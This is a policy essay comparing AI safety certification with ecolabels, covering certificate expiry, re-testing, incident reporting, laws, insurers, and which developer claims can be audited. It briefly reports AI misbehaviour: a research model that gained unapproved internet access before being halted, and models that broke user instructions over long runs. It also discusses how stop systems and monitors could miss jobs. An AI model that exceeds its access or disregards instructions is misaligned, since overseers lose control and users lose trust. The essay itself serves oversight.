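Anthropic already holds a limited company certificate. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs* reports that the company's AI management system is certified under ISO/IEC 42001. That system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures Anthropic uses to run its AI work.

Such a certificate doesn't show that Claude is safe. In principle, a company could find a dangerous ability in a model, document and assess it, accept the risk, and still keep its certificate because it had followed its procedures.

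The announcement shows how easily readers could get the wrong idea. Enterprise AI World lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended" among the things the certificate validated. A hurried reader might conclude that an outside auditor had tested Claude and found that it behaves as intended. Anthropic's spokesperson was more careful, and hoped the certificate would give further assurance of the company's commitment to safety.

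One article can't show how many buyers would misread the certificate. A programme operator could find out before launching its seal by showing a draft to a few hundred likely buyers and asking what they think it covers. If many thought the certifier had tested the model, the operator could print a plain statement beside the seal, such as "The certifier audited the company's procedures but did not test any model."

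### Better than the rest, or safe enough?

A buyer choosing a labelled paint only needs to believe that it is better than most alternatives, but people would probably read an AI safety certificate as a promise that the model is safe enough to use, whatever its terms said.

GPT-6 Astra shows how much these meanings can differ. OpenAI introduced it as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", which compares it with other models. *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that its cyber abilities meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold. Both statements could be true. If a programme gave a seal to the best-behaved model each year, GPT-6 Astra might earn one while also being among the models that could do the most damage if misused.

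Relative marks are still useful for less severe problems. A buyer choosing a chatbot for a town hall might want to know which ones make the fewest mistakes about voting, even if none is perfect. The operator should give such a ranking a different name and design from any certificate about severe danger, so that buyers don't mistake "fewest errors" for "safe".

ISO's definition of fitness for purpose for ecolabels, the ability to serve "a defined purpose under specific conditions", would help with the wording of both. A certificate could likewise confirm, for example, that a coding agent is fit for editing a company's internal software while a sandbox keeps it off the internet. Hospital staff could then see that the certificate didn't cover patient records.

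### What would a wrong certificate cost?

If a certified paint contains 12 grams of solvent per litre instead of the permitted 10, each litre releases 2 grams too much, or two tonnes across a million litres. The harm is real but builds up slowly, and the programme can stop it by withdrawing the licence.

The harm from many AI errors also adds up case by case. A chatbot that gives the wrong voter registration deadline may keep one person from voting, and the damage grows with the number of people who ask. Severe risks are different because a single failure could cause severe harm. As an invented example, suppose a wrong ecolabel causes €10,000 of damage on average, and a wrong AI certificate contributes to an attack that causes €1 billion. That attack would do as much damage as 100,000 wrong ecolabels. Most wrong AI certificates would not lead to an attack, but the certifier can't know in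 advance which ones will.

A false certificate could also be worse than none. A bank that trusted it might skip precautions it would otherwise have taken, such as testing an AI agent itself and limiting what the agent can reach. Since every customer of a service uses copies of the same model, one undetected flaw could affect all of them at once. But the developer of a closed model, unlike a paint maker, can fix every copy without a recall.

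### When should a certificate expire?

ISO lets each programme operator decide how long its ecolabel criteria stay valid. Management system certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. At the pace METR reported, AI time horizons would grow about 1,000-fold in three years.

Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. GPT-6.2 had poorer results on mentioning obstacles, which is a reason not to transfer a certificate automatically from one version to the next, even if most scores stay the same.

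Unlike a claim about a paint's solvent emissions, a claim about a model's safeguards can become false even if the developer changes nothing, because the safeguards may stop working once somebody publishes a new way around them. Certificates for safeguards therefore need to expire quickly, perhaps after six months. Claims about a company's procedures could last longer, with yearly audits.

A fixed expiry date is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. But a model could become dangerous the day after a test and keep its certificate for months, so expiry dates must be combined with other checks.

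### Which changes should trigger a new test?

ISO 14024 leaves the licence holder to judge which changes affect conformity. An AI developer may not know what a new instruction will do until it has tested it, so an AI scheme should list the changes in advance:

| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| New weights, or further training | Full test before the certificate applies to the new version |
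| New instructions, filters or tools | Notice to the certifier and a short set of automatic tests |
| New hardware or software for running the model | Comparison of old and new answers to sample prompts |
| A new interface, such as an API | Separate test, or a clear statement that the certificate doesn't cover it |
| Weaker monitoring or looser rules on bans | Review of every claim that relied on the old rules |
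| A correction to published test results | Review of the certification decision |

Developers sometimes correct their published results. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of "a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The model hadn't changed, but a certifier that relied on the old scores would have needed to review its decision.

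Slow re-testing could discourage improvements. A developer that found a dangerous gap in a filter might hesitate to close it if the fix suspended the certificate for a month. The scheme should let developers make urgent safety fixes immediately, with re-testing afterwards. For routine changes, the certifier could run a small set of confidential questions within hours and order a full test only if the results got worse.

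The developer should also keep a working copy of each certified configuration. ISO notes that ecolabel programmes can require records to be kept while a product is on the market and until the end of its life. If a customer complained about how an AI agent behaved in March, the certifier could then repeat the test on the March version, even if the developer had since replaced it.

### Learning from incidents

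Some problems appear only when a model is in use, so a certifier needs reports of them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such reports voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports on worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, and has begun to add separate, more frequent reports on model behaviour.

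These reports are useful, but the developer chooses what to include and when to publish. A certificate holder should have to tell the certifier about a serious incident within days, even if the public report comes later. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the certifier could read the full version in confidence.

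The penalty should fall on late or missing reports. If every report put the certificate at risk, developers would have a reason to look less carefully for incidents, and the developer with the worst monitoring would appear to have the fewest problems.

### Monitoring between tests

Outsiders can monitor some behaviour without waiting for the developer to report it. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, MIT researchers asked a dozen AI models 12,000 election questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the analysis of 151,872 answers from the seven AI services in the midterm test. The analysis found significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions, which a certifier testing only in English would have missed.

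A certifier could do the same through ordinary customer accounts, much as an ecolabel programme might buy a labelled paint in a shop. This would make it harder for the developer to give the certifier's questions special treatment. The certifier should use every interface the certificate covers, to avoid another argument like the one over Claude's API.

This approach works best for common errors with checkable answers, such as election dates. It can't reveal what happens inside the company, and it would probably miss a rare failure that takes an attacker days to produce. Developers can see much more because they have records of real use. Anthropic estimated from a one-week sample in September that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked who or what to vote for. A certifier could ask for similar counts of blocked attacks or banned accounts, with safeguards for users' privacy, and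 check how the developer produced the counts.

### Suspending a certificate

A certifier should be able to suspend an AI certificate quickly and reverse the suspension easily, because it will often have reason for doubt long before it has proof. The programme's rules could require automatic suspension if the developer hid a listed change, missed a deadline for reporting an incident or failed a repeat test. The developer could appeal, but the suspension would stay in force during the appeal.

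Customers would need time to respond. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model can't replace it quickly, so the notice should state which claim is in doubt and what users can do in the meantime, such as turning off a tool. The certifier could publish this on a web page that the seal links to and update it within minutes, whereas a paint programme can't change the labels on tins already in shops.

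Suspension is least effective for open-weight models. The certifier can remove a model from its register, but people who have downloaded it can keep using it, and the developer cannot add a safeguard to their copies. A certifier should therefore be more cautious about certifying an open-weight model, and should assume that users will remove any protection they can.

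## Who would make developers take part and punish false seals?

ISO 14024 requires ecolabel programmes to be voluntary, so a manufacturer applies only if it expects the label to bring in more than the fees, tests and reformulation cost. An AI developer would make the same calculation about a safety certificate unless the law required one. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, but it did not create a certificate or seal.

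### What makes a company apply for an ecolabel?

Some shoppers prefer labelled products, but that may not be enough to make companies take part. The invented paint manufacturer sells €3 million of labelled paint a year and pays €3,000 for its licence. If the label raises sales by 1% and the company keeps 10% of each sale as profit, it earns an extra €3,000, which covers the licence fee but not the laboratory tests.

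Large buyers can give producers a stronger incentive to get certified than individual shoppers can, because a retailer that stocks only labelled paint makes the choice for thousands of shoppers. Even a badge in an online shop may help, and in 2020 Amazon began giving one to products with certifications it accepts.

Public bodies also buy on a large scale. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a town buying paint for its schools can require a label if its criteria are objectively verifiable, interested groups could help set them, and the company applying for the label has no decisive influence over them. The town must also accept equivalent labels. These conditions are similar to ISO 14024's rules. They aren't limited to environmental labels, so a public hospital could probably require an AI safety certificate on the same terms.

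The European Commission's *EU Ecolabel surges ahead* (2026) reports that 3,541 licences covered 116,692 products in March 2026. The number of products had grown by 7% in six months and the number of licences by 5%. The product count overstates the label's popularity among companies, because one licence covers about 33 products on average. The EU Ecolabel office in Germany reports that furniture accounted for 4,963 of the 7,596 products added.

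### The EU's ban on unsupported green labels

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) gives companies a legal reason to choose a well-run label. Since 27 September 2026, its rules have banned sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* says that almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU had very weak verification or none.

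The directive defines a certification scheme as a third-party verification scheme with public terms, open to every trader that can meet its requirements. It must also have procedures for withdrawing the label. Its other conditions overlap with the three ISO rules:

| Subject | ISO 14024 | Directive 2024/825 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | The programme operator may also be the certifier if it can show that it is impartial | The monitor needs "independence from both the scheme owner and the trader" |
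| Determination methods | Each criterion needs a suitable test or other check | Monitoring must follow "an objective procedure" |
| Open standard-setting | Interested parties can study the sources, comment and get a response | The owner must consult "relevant experts and stakeholders" |

The directive is stricter than ISO on conflicts of interest. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) says that the scheme's owner and its monitor must be separate legal entities, even if an international standard would let one body do both. But a company that displays the label may own the scheme, as long as competitors can join on fair terms. A paint maker could therefore write the criteria for its own label and have an outsider check whether its paint meets them.

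The other two conditions are looser than ISO's because the definition doesn't require a scheme to answer comments or to prefer recognised tests. A monitor could objectively carry out the test a scheme chose and still miss most of the solvent in a paint.

A good label also lets companies make claims that are otherwise banned. The directive prohibits vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, which it can do by holding the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised ISO 14024 label, such as the Nordic Swan. Some paints still couldn't carry such claims, because EU chemicals law restricts this wording on hazardous mixtures.

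An AI safety seal would fall under the new ban only if it promoted a product's environmental or social characteristics, such as respect for human rights. Other EU consumer rules, which apply to any product, prohibit a company from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved its product and from misleading consumers about test results. A developer that invented a seal for its chatbot would break these rules, but a real seal with weak criteria might well be legal. The rules also protect only consumers, not a bank or hospital buying AI for its own use.

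### The US rules on ties to a certifier

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Green Guides explain how the ban applies to environmental marketing, and the 2012 edition has a section on certificates and seals. Under that section, a company should disclose any "material connection" to the certifier, a tie that could change how much buyers trust the seal. Even with a certificate, the company is still responsible for having evidence for its claims.

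Under the guides, paying a reasonable certification fee doesn't count as a material connection, because buyers expect companies to pay for certification. But buyers may not expect a company to choose a lenient certifier, as many plants in Gujarat seem to have done.

In 2017, the FTC alleged that the paint company Benjamin Moore had not told buyers that the "Green Promise" seal it used to market paint was its own. The company settled and agreed to disclose such connections to seals in future. It paid no fine for the seal, but it could be fined for breaking the agreement.

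The Green Guides don't cover AI safety, but the ban on deception applies to AI companies and to those who certify them. In 2014, the FTC settled a case against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, for $200,000. The FTC said TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases.

### Which AI laws require an outside check?

A developer may have a legal duty to publish its safety plans without having to let anyone audit them. A ban on false statements is different again, because it applies to what a company chooses to say as well as to what it must publish. The main laws and proposals differ most on outside checks:

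| Law or policy | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The Code does, with exceptions, but signing it is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, every year from January 2028 |
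| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No, but they regulate auditors |
| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, released in June 2026 | Yes, twice a year if Congress passed it as drafted |
| US federal testing framework | Officially voluntary | Not formally |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Developers can do the evaluations themselves, but the EU's Code of Practice also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

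California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes.

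Illinois modeled its law on the other two states' laws but kept the audit requirement. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so few large developers could avoid all three laws.

### What Illinois auditors will check

SB 315 applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Auditors will get access to the material they reasonably need. In each report, they must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. They must also disclose their conflicts of interest and methods, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The state's attorney general can see the full report, but the developer only has to publish a high-level summary.

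The audit measures a developer largely against its own framework, so a developer that promises to test "where appropriate" almost can't fail, unlike one that promises to test every model each month. The law could therefore encourage developers to promise less.

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for AI safety. In a letter opposing another bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The shortage they described is real, although they had an interest in avoiding audits.

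### Penalties for false safety claims

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect an honest mistake in a difficult test. A developer that displayed a safety certificate it knew it had lost would have a much weaker defence.

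The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum for a first violation in Illinois, rising to $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.005%. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models set a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $600 million for the same company. The EU can impose such a fine for misleading the Commission when it requests information, but this part of the Act does not generally ban misleading the public.

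If large customers required a certificate in their contracts, losing it might cost a developer more than an American fine. A certification programme can also protect its seal under trademark law and sue anyone who uses it unlicensed, rather than wait for a regulator to act.

### Testing by the US government

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the resulting system is compulsory in practice. Also in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July.

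The government can put more pressure on a developer than a seal could. But The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Buyers who don't know the criteria can't judge a model's safety from its release. ISO 14024 would not allow a programme to withhold its criteria like this.

The draft Great American AI Act would be more open. A federal centre would license private verifiers, set conflict-of-interest rules for them and publish summaries of their findings. Verifiers would also judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, so developers would find it harder to pass by promising very little.

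### California's voluntary verifiers

SB 813 is closer to the ecolabel model. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and when they lose that status. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO.

The law addresses all three ISO subjects, some more fully than others. IVOs may charge the developers they assess a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must also manage other conflicts of interest and can't be controlled by the developer. The law doesn't stop developers from choosing an IVO they expect to be lenient. The agency must convene working groups on standard-setting that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the findings to the legislature.

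Determination methods get the least attention. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, which the agency considers when deciding whether the applicant qualifies, so two IVOs could assess the same model differently. An earlier version would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards, which might have prevented this.

AB 1405 adds a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. They can't do an audit if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting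 one during the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of a job offer soon afterwards.

California removed the biggest reward for taking part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that would have protected developers from being sued over harm caused by certified models. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. This rule is better for victims, especially while tests are unreliable, but it gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit.

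### Should certification be compulsory?

A voluntary scheme can start with a few willing companies and correct its mistakes before anyone depends on it. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported the 2025 bill partly for its flexibility and warned lawmakers against deciding the rules too early.

Careful developers would probably be the first to apply for a voluntary certificate, but they may not be the ones that most need checking. As an invented example, suppose four careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a careless one has a 5% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 7%. If the certificate halved the risk at the four careful developers, the total would fall to about 6%. Halving the risk at the careless developer alone would lower the total to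 about 4.4%.

A missing seal might still put pressure on a careless developer. If four out of five frontier developers had one, buyers would wonder why the fifth didn't. Ecolabels rarely have this effect, because most products in a shop don't carry one. The pressure would work only if buyers cared about the seal, and an attacker looking for weak safeguards might prefer a model without one.

A voluntary seal that is easy to get can attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Good sites needed the seal less, and TRUSTe did little to keep bad ones out. Strict criteria would help prevent this, but they would also discourage some applicants.

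Compulsory audits cover careless companies, but they don't ensure that auditors report honestly. Pollution audits were compulsory in Gujarat, and auditors still often filed false reports. Legislators may also set requirements that developers already meet, then leave them unchanged for years. Weak criteria could be harder to replace once they are compulsory, because companies would have built their procedures around them.

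Some developers want stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that qualified third parties should test powerful models for specified severe risks, and that the government should be able to block a release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315. Large developers can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals, so their support may partly reflect self-interest. But the law's revenue threshold exempts small companies.

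The best arrangement would probably combine a compulsory audit with a voluntary certificate. The law would require every frontier developer to open its records to an auditor and report serious incidents truthfully. A developer that wanted to advertise a stronger claim could apply for a certificate with stricter criteria. The certifier could correct those criteria without waiting for a legislature.

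### Insurers and large customers

Insurers could create demand for certificates without a new law. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, mention insurance, procurement and investors' demands as ways to spread audits. There is a precedent in electrical safety, where fire insurers in the 1890s supported the testing laboratory that became UL.

Suppose a company that uses AI agents has a 1% chance each year of a $50 million loss. An insurer covering that loss would pay an average of $500,000 a year. If using certified agents halved that chance, the insurer would save $250,000 a year and could offer a discount. It would also want the certificate to be accurate, because it would pay for the certifier's mistakes. The insurer would therefore have better incentives than a developer when choosing a certifier.

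Pressure from insurers works best for common losses, such as leaked customer records, because insurers can learn from past claims. They have no such record for severe AI disasters. Policies also cap what the insurer pays. If an attack caused $1 billion of harm and the policy covered $50 million, the insurer would have a direct financial reason to prevent only 5% of the loss. Some insurers might exclude such attacks from their policies.

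A large customer such as a bank could make a certificate a condition of its contract with a developer, demand prompt notice if the certificate is suspended and keep the right to leave. Its leverage would depend on having another developer to turn to, and only a few work at the frontier. A group of banks or hospitals buying together would have more influence, and if they all accepted the same certificate, a developer could satisfy them with one audit.

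## Which AI safety claims could be certified today?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls aren't due until a month later, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no written standards to check those controls against. The auditors' success will also depend on which claims they examine, because a team could settle one of OpenAI's claims in an afternoon with a stopwatch, but testing couldn't settle some of the others.

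The table sorts safety claims by the evidence that would settle them. All the examples come from OpenAI, so the differences between them don't reflect differences between companies.

| Kind of claim | OpenAI's claim | Evidence needed | Pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed a procedure | Each model goes through a safety review before release | Release logs and dated reviews | Yes |
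| A safeguard performs to a stated figure | A central system stops a job's output within 35 seconds | Timed trials | Yes |
| A model has or lacks a capability | GPT-6 Astra has "Critical" cyber capabilities | Confirmed successes against agreed targets | Yes for "has", if the definition is precise; no for "lacks" |
| A model tends to behave well | A retrained model "remained aligned" on long tasks | Failure rates in tests and real use | Only for a narrow, stated failure rate |
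| The remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI releases a model only if its remaining risks are acceptable | A reasoned argument and a decision about how much risk to take | No |

### A review before every release

OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the review covers the model and its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

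A certifier could turn this into a criterion that requires the company to complete a written review of a model and its safeguards before anyone at a new stage can use the model. The certifier would check the documents for every model that moved to a new stage during the year, and back this up with interviews.

The auditor should start with the logs of which models staff and customers could use, then look for a review of each, because a model released without a review wouldn't appear in the company's folder of reviews. The company would fail if the logs showed 14 releases and it produced 14 reviews, but one review was dated two days after the model's release.

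The criterion also has to define what counts as a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may run many versions at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for a single customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A criterion that covered only named public releases would encourage what they call "portfolio blindness", the mistake of auditing only the most visible system.

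A pass would show that the reviews took place on time, but not that they were any good. Even a model that management released against its advisers' recommendation would pass. The certifier could require management to record its reasons whenever it overrules the advisers.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the central stop system of that name, measures the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", while the Japanese account measures them from the moment the system receives the order. These could be minutes apart if the person who decides has to find a colleague with permission to press the button, so the criterion must state when the 35 seconds begin.

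The certifier could then order halts on harmless jobs and time them. If 300 halts were all on time, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are late. Run one after another, 300 halts of 35 seconds take less than three hours. The trials should cover training, evaluation and data processing, since the system might work for one and not another. If the certifier ran 100 trials of each type and all were on time, it could rule out only failure rates above about 3% for that type.

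An engineer could also check what causes the 35-second delay. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the system briefly stores the result of its check on whether a job has permission to run. The storage time should limit the delay, and inspecting the settings might reveal a rare slow case that the trials missed.

OpenAI also says that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model. Timed trials can't confirm this, because a job that never registered with Control Room would not appear in them. The auditor would have to compare Control Room's list with independent records of what the company's chips were doing, which requires much deeper access.

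A certificate for the 35-second halt could be accurate but falsely reassuring. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If most of that time passed before anyone ordered a halt, a 35-second system would hardly have shortened it. A better certificate would also limit the time between the first alert and the halt, which is just as easy to judge as a pass or fail.

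### The "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the company now believed Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened" systems. To give a yes-or-no answer, a certifier would have to replace both words with something it could count. For example, the criterion might require working attacks on at least five of ten systems that independent security experts chose, using fixed tools and a fixed amount of computing. The tests would take place in a closed environment, and the experts would confirm that each flaw was new and each attack worked.

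Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a second assessor has nothing definite to check.

Certifying that a model lacks a capability is much harder, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers used poor tools or gave up too early. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A certifier could report that it found no working attacks with the tools and effort it used, but it couldn't promise that nobody else would find one.

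Unfortunately, a developer is more likely to want a certificate that its model is below the threshold. A developer that wrongly rates a model "Critical" pays for safeguards it didn't need, with little loss to the public, but one that wrongly rates a model below "Critical" may release something dangerous without enough protection. A certifier could therefore accept a "Critical" rating on fairly modest evidence, such as the UK institute's cyber-range results, and focus mostly on models that developers rate just below the threshold.

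### A model that "remained aligned"

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It trained the model to remember them better, and reported that this produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (a rollout is one complete attempt at a task).

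Nobody can test this claim until someone decides which actions count as failures. One criterion could be that the model breaks an explicit user instruction in fewer than 1 in 200 coding sessions of at least six hours. OpenAI already replays records of past work in Codex to measure how a new model tends to behave. A certifier could choose the records itself, run the sessions again and have people grade the results. If it found three failures in 2,000 sessions, the true rate would plausibly lie between 0.03% and 0.44%. The model would pass because that whole range is below the 0.5% limit.

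That result would cover one kind of failure in one kind of work. OpenAI built its new tests from failures that staff had seen. A good score on them is decent evidence that those failures have become rarer, but weak evidence about failures that nobody has noticed. A certifier could therefore pass the claim about instructions but should refuse to certify that the model is "aligned".

### "Acceptable" risk

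Before releasing a model under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The document must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the framework doesn't give a numerical probability above which OpenAI would consider the risk of such an incident too high.

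A number would make the claim clearer, but no laboratory could measure whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a model created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that severe. A software company that earns millions from the model might accept that risk, while someone who lives near a chemical plant and never uses AI might not.

A certifier could still check that the justification existed before the release and listed the conditions that would undermine it. These would be procedural checks with a clear pass or fail. The certificate should then say that the developer "documented its reasons for accepting the risk" and avoid the word "acceptable", which readers would take as the certifier's opinion.

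### Verified figures without a verdict

For claims that can't have a sensible pass mark, a certifier could verify the developer's figures without judging whether they are good enough, as verifiers do for environmental product declarations. The certifier would confirm each figure and the conditions under which it was measured, including the model version, safeguards, tools and number of attempts. It would also check that the developer had reported every run. A verified statement might read: "In 2,000 coding sessions of at least six hours, this version broke an explicit instruction in three."

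The reader could conclude that the figure was accurate under those conditions, but would have to decide whether three failures were too many. A bank with its own security team could probably make that judgment, but a small school probably couldn't.

Verifiers wouldn't need to repeat every test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. When they repeat a test, they often find subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original setup or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. To repeat a test properly, they need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the prompts and scoring rules, which can be hard to get.

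Paint makers that publish product declarations calculate their figures using rules shared across the product category. The Frontier Model Forum notes that no such technical standards exist for testing dangerous AI capabilities, which makes results difficult to compare. A buyer might therefore trust verified figures from two developers and still not know which model was safer.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

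Accountants can give two strengths of conclusion under ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking something other than past financial results, as Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. After a *reasonable assurance* engagement, they give a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company reviewed every model before release." After a *limited assurance* engagement, they say only that they found nothing to suggest that the company's statement was materially wrong.

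To give limited assurance on OpenAI's review claim, an auditor might read the policy, interview a few managers and check a handful of releases. Reasonable assurance would require enough work to support a positive opinion that the claim is accurate, and would probably include searching the release logs for models that had skipped their review. In a limited engagement, the auditor may miss a problem by not looking where it was. Reasonable assurance is still an opinion based on evidence, and it can be wrong.

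ISAE 3000 also distinguishes engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, OpenAI could time its own halts and have the auditor check the results. In a direct engagement, the auditor could order the halts and time them. A reader who doubts the company's honesty would prefer the direct engagement, because it gives OpenAI less opportunity to pick favourable trials.

Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and provides less certainty, but it doesn't make vague claims certifiable. Both levels require criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and there are no such criteria for "the model is aligned".

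Another risk is that customers could mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system, as Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance. She welcomes a new American service that combines accountants' examinations of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The retests would help keep the conclusions current, but readers would still need to know which risks the tests left out.

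### Expert review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Suppose a developer argues that releasing a model won't noticeably increase the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals. Its case might depend on four points:

- the model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with such attacks;
- the company bans any account that makes ten of these requests;
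- attackers can't easily open new accounts after a ban;
- thieves can't steal the model and remove its safeguards.

A certifier could pass or fail the refusal rate and the procedure for bans. The other two points need expert judgement, as does the question of whether all four are enough to support the conclusion. If the argument needs all four points, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the argument has only a 66% chance of holding.

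The Frontier Model Forum describes how reviewers would trace the argument in a safety case from the evidence to the conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. It says this works best when reviewers have enough time and can discuss problems with the developer repeatedly. Those discussions should improve the safety case, but a reviewer who has helped to repair an argument may become biased in its favour, so someone else should make the final judgement.

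Readers of the review could learn whether named experts found the reasoning convincing or found specific weaknesses in it. Another panel might disagree, so the reviewers should publish any dissenting opinions. Expert review is probably the best alternative for claims about acceptable risk, because experts can judge whether the evidence supports the developer's risk estimate and leave governments and the public to decide how much risk to tolerate.

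Full safety cases for frontier models are some way off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Reviewers should expect incomplete cases for now, and a review that lists the gaps would be more useful than one that only gives a verdict.

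### How deeply did the auditors look?

Brundage and colleagues call their four assurance levels AALs, short for AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, auditors see more, check more for themselves and take less on trust:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | What a reader can conclude from a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
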